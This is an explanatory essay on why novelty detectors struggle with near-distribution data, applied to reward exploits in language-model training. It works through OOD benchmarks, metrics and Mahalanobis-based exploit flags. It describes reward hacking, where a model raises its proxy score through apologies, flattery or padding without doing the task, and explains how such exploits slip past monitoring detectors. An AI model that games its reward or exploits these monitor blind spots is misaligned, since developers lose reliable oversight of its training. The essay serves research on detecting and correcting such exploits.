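# Subtle reward exploits in text and the weakness of novelty detection near the training distribution

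## Novelty detection, reward proxies and the argument that joins them

Novelty detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with recognising unfamiliar data. Developers train a model on one finite set of examples and test it on another, and nobody knows how well it works beyond those examples. A novelty detector flags items that look unlike them.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may need such a flag during training. Developers train them partly by having the model write answers, scoring those answers with an automatic signal, and making the high-scoring kind more frequent. The signal is a reward proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want from an answer. Because the proxy is imperfect, training can produce bad answers that score well. A novelty detector might catch these answers if they look strange, but it might miss those that look almost like ordinary good answers,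 since detectors reputedly work well on plainly foreign data and badly on data similar to what they were trained on.

### How a novelty detector works

A detector needs reference data to define what counts as normal, a score for how far an item departs from it, and a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, write the decision as

G(x) = 1 if S(x) ≥ λ, and G(x) = 0 if S(x) < λ,

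where S(x) is the score of item x, λ is the threshold, and 1 means a flag.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which must label every photo "cat" or "dog". A simple novelty score measures the classifier's lack of confidence as one minus the probability of its top label. Suppose scores above 0.3 trigger a flag. An ordinary dog gets "dog" with probability 0.97, scores 0.03 and passes. A house gets "dog" with probability 0.55, scores 0.45 and is flagged. A fox might get "dog" with probability 0.92, score 0.08 and pass, although the reference data contained no foxes.

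The ordinary dog is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same distribution as the reference data. The fox and the house are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different one. The fox is near-OOD because it resembles the reference data in style and content, and the house is far-OOD because it plainly differs.

The literature uses its terms inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five closely related problems: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, outlier detection and OOD detection. Some papers distinguish them finely. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), for example, calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty. "Novelty detector" can refer to any score and threshold that flag an item as unlike the reference data. The flag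 doesn't measure quality, so a detector may flag an excellent answer in an odd style and miss a mistake that looks familiar.

### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Here the positives are OOD items and the negatives are reference items. Suppose three OOD items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two reference items score 0.5 and 0.1. The OOD item scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.2 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

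AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how rare bad answers are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that AUROC is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other. If one answer in a thousand is bad, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary answers raises about fifty false alarms for each bad answer there is to find.

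FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD items as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution items that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD items. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution items as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD items that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution items.

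The two versions can give very different results for the same detector and the same scores. Suppose there are 100 reference items and 100 OOD items, and 90 of the OOD items score very high while the other 10 score just like reference items. To catch 95 OOD items, the threshold has to fall to the middle of the reference scores, which flags half the reference items, so FPR95 is 50%. Under the reversed convention, the threshold sits near the top of the reference scores, and only about ten OOD items score below it and are missed, so FPR95 is roughly 10%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers in this field cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so.

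### Training a language model against a reward proxy

A language model first learns to continue text, so when asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, whose outputs represent normal behaviour before any optimisation against the reward.

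To build the reward, developers collect people's choices between two answers, because choosing is much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

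A reward model is a network that learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer y to prompt x a single number r(x, y), and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices:

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the PRISM pair, the winner is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice, so a reward model may end up rewarding caution.

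Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Left alone, this step can carry the model a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. Liu and colleagues write the goal as choosing the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average score of the model's own answers, π_ref is the reference model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the two output distributions lie apart. It is the average, over answers that the optimised model writes, of the logarithm of the probability that model gives the answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. If the optimised model made each of its answers e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the reference model does, the divergence would be 1 nat. Lambert, whose textbook runs to a November 2026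 edition, describes this penalty as the most popular form of restraint in 2026.

The goal has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ).

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. With τ = 1, if one answer scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. An answer that the reference model would almost never write needs a very high score to become common, but flattery that the reference model already produces occasionally needs only a modest one.

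Best-of-n selects for high scores without further training. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. In Lambert's worked example, four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first.

Under Zhang and colleagues' strict formal definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD), practically all of the new distribution must lie where the reference distribution has practically no mass. Best-of-n sampling can never meet this definition for a fixed n, because keeping the best of n draws multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. Its answers are OOD only in the looser sense that they come from a different distribution, which overlaps with the reference distribution.

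Some reward proxies use no learned model. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final result or run tests. Liu and colleagues caution that such checks usually measure only a narrow notion of quality, so they can also diverge from what people want.

### Exploits, and why a correction plan needs a warning

A reward exploit is an output that scores high on the proxy without having the quality the proxy should measure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model can then raise its score by adding "I'm sorry" to an answer without improving it. Exploits range from strings of rare tokens to fluent, confident padding. A subtle exploit is one that closely resembles an ordinary good answer to the same prompt.

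Testing the reward model beforehand offers limited protection. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and answers, and its developers test it on held-out comparisons of the same sort. Optimisation then shifts the language model's answers to another distribution, which may favour answers that were rare or absent in the first, so accuracy on the held-out comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on the new answers. The shift is also not random. Even if the reward model's average error is small, selecting for high scores partly selects for answers it scores far above their true quality.

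So developers keep correcting the proxy. Lambert reports a working assumption that the best comparisons use answers from a recent version of the model in training, so that the next reward model learns about the kind of answers the model currently gives. Collecting these comparisons well can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Developers also have to decide when the current reward model is no longer trustworthy and which answers a person should review. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers two aids to that decision, a limit on how far the model may drift from a trusted reference distribution and indicators for when to stop training early.

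Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build such an indicator from a novelty detector. Their reference data are answers from the fine-tuned model. The reward model maps each answer to a point in a compressed internal space. The answer's score is the point's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean of the reference data with each direction scaled by how much those data vary along it. The method assumes that the reference points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and converts the squared distance into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. An answer is flagged as an exploit if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. Developers can track the share of flagged answers during training and stop if it rises. If the Gaussian assumption holds, a threshold of 0.01 also flags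 about 1% of ordinary answers, so only a share above that level suggests exploitation.

The method equates being unusual with being an exploit. Everything therefore hangs on whether exploits are unusual enough.

### The argument

The pessimistic case has three premises:

1. Novelty detectors are weak on near-OOD data.
2. Reward exploits in text are mostly near-OOD.
3. Correcting the proxy in time depends on novelty detectors.

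Therefore many reward exploits will go uncorrected.

The premise about detectors would be false if some practical detector separated near-OOD data from reference data about as well as it separates far-OOD data. For benchmarks built on small images, Zhang and colleagues sorted their OOD datasets into near and far by content. ImageNet's thousand classes make that sorting ambiguous, so there they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were to detect. The gap between the near and far ImageNet groups is therefore partly a result of the sorting, which makes it weaker evidence for the premise.

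The premise about exploits would be false if the exploits that optimisation produces were mostly far from the reference model's ordinary answers, as measured in the detector's internal features. An answer that looks polite and fluent to a person may be very unusual in those features, so the detector could easily catch an exploit that a reader would miss. Unless someone measures both how near exploits seem to readers and how near they are in the detector's features, the argument conflates the two.

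The premise about correction would be false if something else gave warning early enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking high reward scores with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts, neither of which requires an answer to look unfamiliar. An exploit detector might also give early warning. This is a classifier, probe or prompted model that directly assesses whether an output earns reward without doing the task.

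Novelty scores might be more useful in aggregate than individually. A detector too weak to judge a single answer can still detect a shift in the average score over ten thousand answers. But training is supposed to change the answers, so a shift in the average is not enough to distinguish improvement from exploitation.

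## How large the gap between near and far detection is

Most of the evidence that novelty detectors are weak on near-OOD data comes from experiments on photographs. Researchers train an image classifier on a fixed set of classes, attach a novelty score to it, and test it on a mix of new photos from those classes and photos of other things.

### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Early papers often chose their own test sets, which made their results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one code base. Its near datasets differ from the reference data only in what the pictures show, while its far datasets also differ obviously in style. For a classifier of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing are near and photos of landscapes are far.

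Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods and has four standard benchmarks:

| Reference data | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

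CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. Their far datasets show digits, surface patterns and scenery. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes of ordinary photos, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. SSB-hard contains 49,000 photos from 980 other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked photos.

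Some photos in an "outlier" dataset actually show a reference class, so a detector is right not to flag them. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 such photos from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also kept the classes in the outlier test sets out of the data used by methods that train on outliers. In the first version of the benchmark, the training and test outliers shared classes, which turned the test into ordinary classification.

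### Results on ImageNet

With ImageNet-1K as reference data and ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the classifier, Zhang and colleagues obtained these AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | What it scores | Near | Far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Lack of confidence in the top label | 76.0 | 85.2 | 9.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest training photos in the network's features | 71.1 | 90.2 | 19.1 |
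| ViM | Class scores combined with the part of the features that training photos rarely use | 72.1 | 92.7 | 20.6 |
| ASH | Class scores after deleting much of the network's internal activity | 78.2 | 95.7 | 17.6 |
| Mahalanobis | Scaled distance to the closest class mean | 55.4 | 74.3 | 18.8 |

The softmax score is the oldest and simplest of the five. ASH beats it by 10.5 points on far data but by only 2.2 on near data. Nearest neighbours and ViM score higher than softmax on far data but lower on near data. Across all their methods, Zhang and colleagues found that near and far scores tend to rise together, with near scores rising more slowly. They suggest that researchers may have caused some of this difference by designing and testing detectors mainly on far data.

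The Mahalanobis distance, which Miao and colleagues use to flag unusual answers, does worst here, but its result depends heavily on the network. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) reran 18 detectors on three classifiers. On a vision transformer, a different design of image network, the Mahalanobis distance scored 79.0 on near data and 92.7 on far data. ASH, which scored best on ResNet-50, fell to 53.2 and 51.6, close to guessing. A detector's rank on one network is therefore poor evidence of its rank on another. The near–far gap is more consistent across networks, since most detectors that worked at all on the transformer still scored at least ten points lower on near data.

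### What the gap means in false alarms

An AUROC of 0.78 may sound respectable. The following illustration, with invented score distributions, converts it into false alarms.

Suppose the scores of reference items follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of outliers follow a Gaussian with mean d and the same standard deviation. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.78 gives d ≈ 1.09, and 0.957 gives d ≈ 2.43. To catch 95% of outliers, the threshold must sit 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, so the share of reference items wrongly flagged is

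Φ(1.645 − d).

That is about 71% for the near case and 22% for the far case.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are outliers, and the detector catches 95 of them in both the near and far cases. In the near case it also flags about 7,030 ordinary items, so about 1.3% of the items it flags are outliers. In the far case it flags about 2,150 ordinary items, so about 4.2% are outliers. A reviewer who read all of the roughly 7,100 flagged items in the near case would find 95 outliers, compared with about 71 in the same number of items chosen at random.

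A developer might accept catching fewer than 95% of outliers in exchange for fewer false alarms. With a threshold that flags only 1% of reference items, the detector catches about 11% of the near outliers and 54% of the far ones. About a tenth of its flags are then correct in the near case and about a third in the far case.

Real scores are not Gaussian, but the first pair of figures is close to one measured result. Shin and Kim measured the FPR95 (here, the share of reference photos wrongly flagged) of ASH on ResNet-50 as 63.3% for near detection and 19.5% for far detection.

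Harmless changes of style make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test after adding blurred, restyled and newly collected photos of the same thousand classes to the images a detector should accept. The softmax detector's score fell from 76.0 to 60.8 on near data and from 85.2 to 72.3 on far data, and most detectors lost more than ten points on near data. Harmless changes in a language model's style could lower detection scores in the same way.

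### Whether the sorting produces the gap

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet outlier datasets into near and far groups by difficulty, so the near group would have had lower scores whatever made its datasets hard. The ImageNet table therefore can't show that the scores are lower because the near datasets are more similar to the training data.

OpenOOD also changed which datasets count as far from ImageNet. In the first version, the far group consisted of Textures and two sets of digits. Version 1.5 includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which were not in the far group before. A detector's "far" score on ImageNet therefore covers different datasets in the two versions.

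The CIFAR groups are based on content, so they avoid this circularity, and their gap is much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score reaches 88.0 near and 90.7 far, nearest neighbours 90.6 and 93.0, and ViM 88.7 and 93.5. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score does better on near data, with 80.3 against 77.8. Several other detectors that use the classifier's outputs show the same reversal by smaller margins, whereas ViM (75.0 and 81.7) and the Mahalanobis distance (58.7 and 69.4) still do better on far data. So an image that looks plainly foreign to a person, such as a digit, isn't necessarily easy to detect, because the classifier can be confidently wrong about it.

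Sorting may not explain the whole ImageNet gap, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. ImageNet-200 uses the same outlier datasets as ImageNet-1K, but with a fifth of the classes and a smaller network, and its gap for nearest neighbours is 11.6 points instead of 19.1. The number of reference classes may matter as well as the choice of outliers.

A better test measures similarity independently of the detectors. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no sharp point at which a photo becomes out-of-distribution (OOD), so it measures how far each photo has shifted from the training distribution.

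They measured shift using CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a shared space. Using text prompts in which either the object or the style changes, they learned to split each CLIP representation into a content part and a style part. They then took photos from ImageNet-21K and measured how far each one's content lay from its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. This gave eight levels of semantic shift, from animal subspecies at the lowest to clearly different objects such as gaskets at the highest. They graded style separately in the same way.

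Eight detectors were tested on a ResNet-50 classifier. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The fitted slope for the softmax score was 5.6 points per level, or about 39 points over seven steps. Nearest neighbours gained 6.6 points per level, ASH 5.6 and the Mahalanobis distance 3.5. GradNorm, which uses the classifier's gradients, gained only 1.3 points per level, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features, gained only 0.8. Changes in style had a much weaker effect than changes in content.

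This is the best evidence that similarity itself makes detection harder, because the levels were set without using any of the tested detectors. It probably overstates the effect, for two reasons. First, the lowest levels contain many photos that carry a new label but show a familiar thing, such as an "African bush elephant" when "African elephant" is a reference class. Long and colleagues found that the softmax score reached 68.0 on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5 on the part with larger shifts, which has fewer such labels. That difference reflects both label errors and true similarity, and nobody has separated their effects in that comparison. Second, the slopes were smaller on a set of generated images, at 2.3 points per level for the softmax score and 3.3 for nearest neighbours. The researchers think the classifier picks up traces of the image generator, which would make even images with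 familiar content easier to detect.

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) also sorts classes by meaning. It uses scenes from Places365 as reference data and divides ImageNet classes into familiar, near and far by how closely each relates to those scenes. The ranking of detectors changed with where the boundaries were drawn. On near data, simple confidence scores could beat detectors that train a separate classifier to spot outliers, much as the softmax score beats more elaborate methods in the near column of the ImageNet-1K table.

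### Pretraining and examples of outliers

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) seemed to show that detectors could handle one of the hardest standard near pairs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K told the two apart with an AUROC of 96%, up from the previous best of 85%. Pretraining also helped on a set of genetic sequences, but there AUROC rose from 66% to only 77%.

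They then trained a detector on some examples of out-of-distribution data, a method called outlier exposure. One image from each outlier class raised the CIFAR figure to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.46%. With CLIP, they used the names of the outlier classes instead of images and still beat the previous best results on standard tests.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 94.3% on the same pair without fine-tuning, using DINOv3-L, a network pretrained without labels. Fort and colleagues had considered it important to fine-tune the whole network on labelled reference data. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), fine-tuning the earlier DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K even lowered its results on three of four outlier datasets. Other recent approaches still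 score lower on small photos. The detector in *DUO* (2026), which uses signals from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), averages 83.5% over near pairs built on CIFAR, compared with 79.4% for a rival of the same kind.

In many of these successes, pretraining had already covered the kinds of objects used as outliers. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has learned to recognise aircraft, birds and trucks, so CIFAR-10 photos are outliers only relative to the reference data, and the network can represent them well. These results don't show how well a detector would handle something its pretraining never covered.

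Outlier exposure has a similar limit, because it works best when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 88.3 on near data and 81.4 on far data on CIFAR-100, the second clear case on that benchmark of near detection beating far detection. They trace the near result to the training outliers, which resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. Several methods trained without outliers did better on far data.

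Near outliers are also more useful for training than far ones. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with different outliers, then tested on TinyImageNet, which none had seen as outliers. Images generated to lie close to CIFAR-100 helped most, followed by ordinary CIFAR photos and then photos of house numbers.

### How much of the gap remains

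In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied that lesson to ImageNet. They had an image generator replace the main object in a photo with things from its background, such as a panda with bamboo, while keeping the setting the same. Then they tuned CLIP on the results. Near AUROC rose from 75.5 for NegLabel, the method they built on, to 77.6. Far AUROC rose by almost as much, from 94.3 to 96.2, so the gap stayed at nearly 19 points even though the training images were designed to be near outliers. Their near group also includes a third dataset, ImageNet-O, which makes comparison with other work inexact.

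Shin and Kim targeted near data more directly. For each class, they find the 16 internal directions that its photos use most and measure how unusual a new photo is along those directions alone. They add this measure, at half weight, to an existing detector's score. This raised near AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. For ASH on ResNet-50, near AUROC rose from 78.2 to 81.3, while far AUROC fell from 95.7 to 95.6. A reviewer would hardly notice the improvement on near data. When the detector catches 95% of near photos, the share of reference photos it wrongly flags fell only from 63.3% to 61.3%.

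The table also includes two other results. One is from Zhang and colleagues, who paired ASH with AugMix, a way of varying the training photos. The other, in the last row, averages results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on much stronger networks.

| System, with ImageNet-1K as reference | Near | Far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH on ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 17.6 |
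| ASH on ResNet-50 trained with AugMix | 82.2 | 96.1 | 13.9 |
| CLIP tuned on generated near outliers | 77.6 | 96.2 | 18.7 |
| ASH on ResNet-50 with Shin and Kim's added score | 81.3 | 95.6 | 14.3 |
| EVA02-L, best detector for each dataset | 94.7 | 97.6 | 2.9 |

On the ResNet-50 classifier, about four fifths of the original gap remains, and the best near result of 2026 in this table is slightly below what varied training photos had already achieved in version 1.5. With the stronger EVA02-L network, however, AUROC is 92.7 on SSB-hard and 96.7 on NINCO, compared with 98.8 on OpenImage-O, 99.8 on iNaturalist and 94.1 on Textures. Textures, labeled far, is now harder than NINCO, labeled near, which is another sign that labels based on difficulty depend on the detectors available when they were assigned.

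The 2.9-point gap makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, but a developer who doesn't know which outliers to expect couldn't make that choice. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the classes in SSB-hard. And small differences in AUROC can correspond to larger differences in error rates. With a threshold that accepts 95% of reference photos, the best detectors still accept an average of 25% of the near outliers and 9% of the far ones.

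Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a closer test. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's validation photos had assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. The researchers checked each one and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. These photos had been collected in the same way as the reference data, and human checkers had once accepted them as examples of a reference class.

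On this set, the best AUROC for EVA02-L falls to 84.2, and its best detector accepts 65% of the outliers when it accepts 95% of reference photos. The figures for ResNet-50 are 74.2 and 80%. Better networks have therefore nearly solved the older near datasets, but they are still weak at detecting outliers that are even closer.

A vision-language model can detect outliers by comparing a photo with the names of the reference classes and a list of other names, then flagging the photo if the other names fit better. With SigLIP2-g, the strongest such model tested, 68.9% of the outliers were missed when the other names were dictionary words chosen to be far from every reference class. The miss rate fell to 51.3% with a list of close relatives of each class, written by a language model, and to 6.0% with the outliers' true names. The detectors therefore seem to lack the right names, since the model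 could tell the photos apart well enough once it had them. But a detector given those names is recognising known classes instead of detecting novelty.

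## Why similar data defeats novelty scores

A detector can miss a near outlier for three reasons. The outliers and the reference data may overlap, so that the same item could have come from either. They may differ clearly, but in only a few of the hundreds of features that the score adds up. Or the network may have discarded the difference before the detector computes a score. Judging many items together helps with overlap, and knowing which features to check helps when only a few differ. If the network has discarded the difference, detecting it requires a different network or different training.

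### Overlap

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions that never produce the same item have a TV of 1. If a reference model apologises in 30% of its answers, an optimised model apologises in 50%, and the two write identically otherwise, the TV between them is 0.2.

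Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that this distance limits every detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof comes from work on whether AI-written text can be told from human text, but it holds for any two distributions. At any threshold, the share of outliers a detector catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots that share against the false alarm rate. The highest curve the limit allows starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, then stays there. The area under it is the right-hand side of the formula.

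At a TV of 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.68, and at 0.5 it is 0.875. An AUROC above 0.9 needs a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of outliers with a 1% false alarm rate needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Most pairs of distributions don't reach the ceiling. In the apology example, the best detector flags every apology and gets an AUROC of 0.60, counting ties as half. For two Gaussians with equal variance and a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.64. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states that a detector based on the ratio of the two probabilities attains the bound for every pair. That is true of the combined error rate at one threshold but not of AUROC, as these two examples show.

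Their main point is more useful. If a detector can judge n items together, knowing that all of them came from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. To reach an AUROC of A, they put the number of items needed at the order of

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A)).

In the Gaussian case above, averaging the scores of 20 independent items raises the AUROC from 0.64 to about 0.95, and averaging 50 raises it to 0.99. When the total variation distance is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of items needed to reach the same AUROC. However, averaging only helps identify which source the items came from, not which items are exploits. For example, a thousand answers would show that the optimised model apologises more often, but not which apologies were undeserved.

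Overlap between the outliers and the reference classes can't explain much of the gap on photo benchmarks, because people can tell most near outliers from those classes. The main exceptions are mislabelled items, such as the elephants that Long and colleagues found in their lowest levels of shift.

### Dilution

A detector can miss a difference that is easy to see. Suppose, for example, that a network represents each answer with 768 features, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 across ordinary answers. An exploit shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other 767 unchanged.

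Here the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the 768 squared features. It averages 768 for ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of about 39, and 777 for exploits, with a standard deviation of about 40. The difference of 9 is small compared with the spread within each group, so the AUROC is only about 0.56. A test on the shifted feature alone, which has a mean of 0 for ordinary answers and 3 for exploits, has an AUROC of 0.98.

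With D features and a shift of s, the AUROC of the squared distance is approximately

Φ(s² / √(4D + 4s²)).

| Shift, in standard deviations | Squared distance over 768 features | Test that knows the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.67 | nearly 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.87 | nearly 1.0 |
| 20 | nearly 1.0 | nearly 1.0 |

The distance squares the shift, so a shift of 20 adds 44 times as much to the score as a shift of 3. The same detector on the same features can therefore be excellent on far data and almost useless on near data. The small shift is hard to detect because of the other 767 features, not because exploits overlap too much with ordinary answers. The TV between ordinary answers and exploits shifted by 3 is 0.87, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.99. If a developer somehow knew to keep only 32 features, including the shifted one, the AUROC for the small shift would rise to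 about 0.76.

The shift needn't line up with a single feature. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves that for a Gaussian detector the AUROC depends only on the length of the shift, measured by Mahalanobis distance, and not on its direction. A detector fitted only to reference data cannot find the direction because that data doesn't show where the outliers lie.

One of his experiments shows the effect in text. He fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic, leaving out the group on Macintosh hardware, and then tried to detect posts from that group. Using the network's ordinary features, a linear classifier trained on labelled posts from both the included and omitted groups reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the better of two novelty detectors reached 0.57. He also tried features that recorded how the network's output changed when he switched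 off parts of it. A linear classifier reached 0.88 with those, but none of the novelty detectors he tried exceeded 0.60 with either set of features.

That was his most extreme case. In most of his near settings, the labelled classifier beat the best novelty detector by only 0.02 to 0.10, and in the easiest far setting by almost nothing. An earlier version of the paper reported that this lead grows steadily as outliers get nearer, with a correlation of −0.79 between the lead and the outliers' distance. Balachandran withdrew the claim because his measure of distance was itself a novelty score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. So dilution can be severe on near data, but nobody has shown that it gets steadily worse as similarity increases.

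He also found a bad score with a simpler cause. On a set of scanned documents, his detector scored 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the supposed outliers belonged to a class that was also in the reference data. Retraining without that class raised the score to 0.911. He then checked 24 standard image pairs and found no sign of the same overlap, so it probably doesn't explain the near–far gap on the usual benchmarks.

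### Relative Mahalanobis distance

If irrelevant features drown out the signal, a natural repair is to subtract them. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, do this for reference data that come in classes. The ordinary distance from features z to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where μ_k is the mean of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together within classes. They also compute MD_0(z), the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the reference data regardless of class. The relative distance is the difference:

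RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).

The detector flags an item if its smallest relative distance to any class is large. Along a feature on which the classes don't differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same, so an item's distances to them cancel. The relative distance therefore comes mostly from the features that separate classes.

With CIFAR-100 as reference data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, Ren and colleagues found that the datasets differed mainly along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. The remaining directions contributed much of the ordinary distance but hardly any of the difference between the datasets. Subtracting MD_0 from the ordinary distance raised the AUROC from 75.0 to 81.1. In simulated data with a single useful feature, the AUROC rose from 83.1 to 100.

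The method assumes that outliers differ from the reference data in the same ways that the reference classes differ from one another. If an outlier is shifted along a feature that all classes share, the correction mostly removes that shift along with the noise. With only one class, MD_1 equals MD_0 and every item scores zero. The exploit detector of Miao and colleagues fits a single Gaussian to ordinary answers, so the correction would be useless there until someone sorted the answers into groups. Sorting them by topic might not help, because flattery differs from honest praise along features that don't separate topics such as cooking and law.

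Fine-tuning also removes most of the correction's benefit. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, on requests to a virtual assistant, counting requests outside the assistant's known intents as outliers. The correction raised the AUROC from 75.5 to 92.0 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance reached 97.9 and the relative distance 97.6. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features. On genetic sequences, however, the correction still raised the AUROC from 55.9 to 72.0 after fine-tuning.

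Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found much the same on recent image networks. The relative distance helped in most settings, and helped most on networks not fine-tuned on the reference data. But the useful directions varied between networks, so a developer can't assume that keeping the top 120 will work. Outlier detection with one vision transformer worked best using mainly the directions in which its features varied least, the opposite of the CIFAR result.

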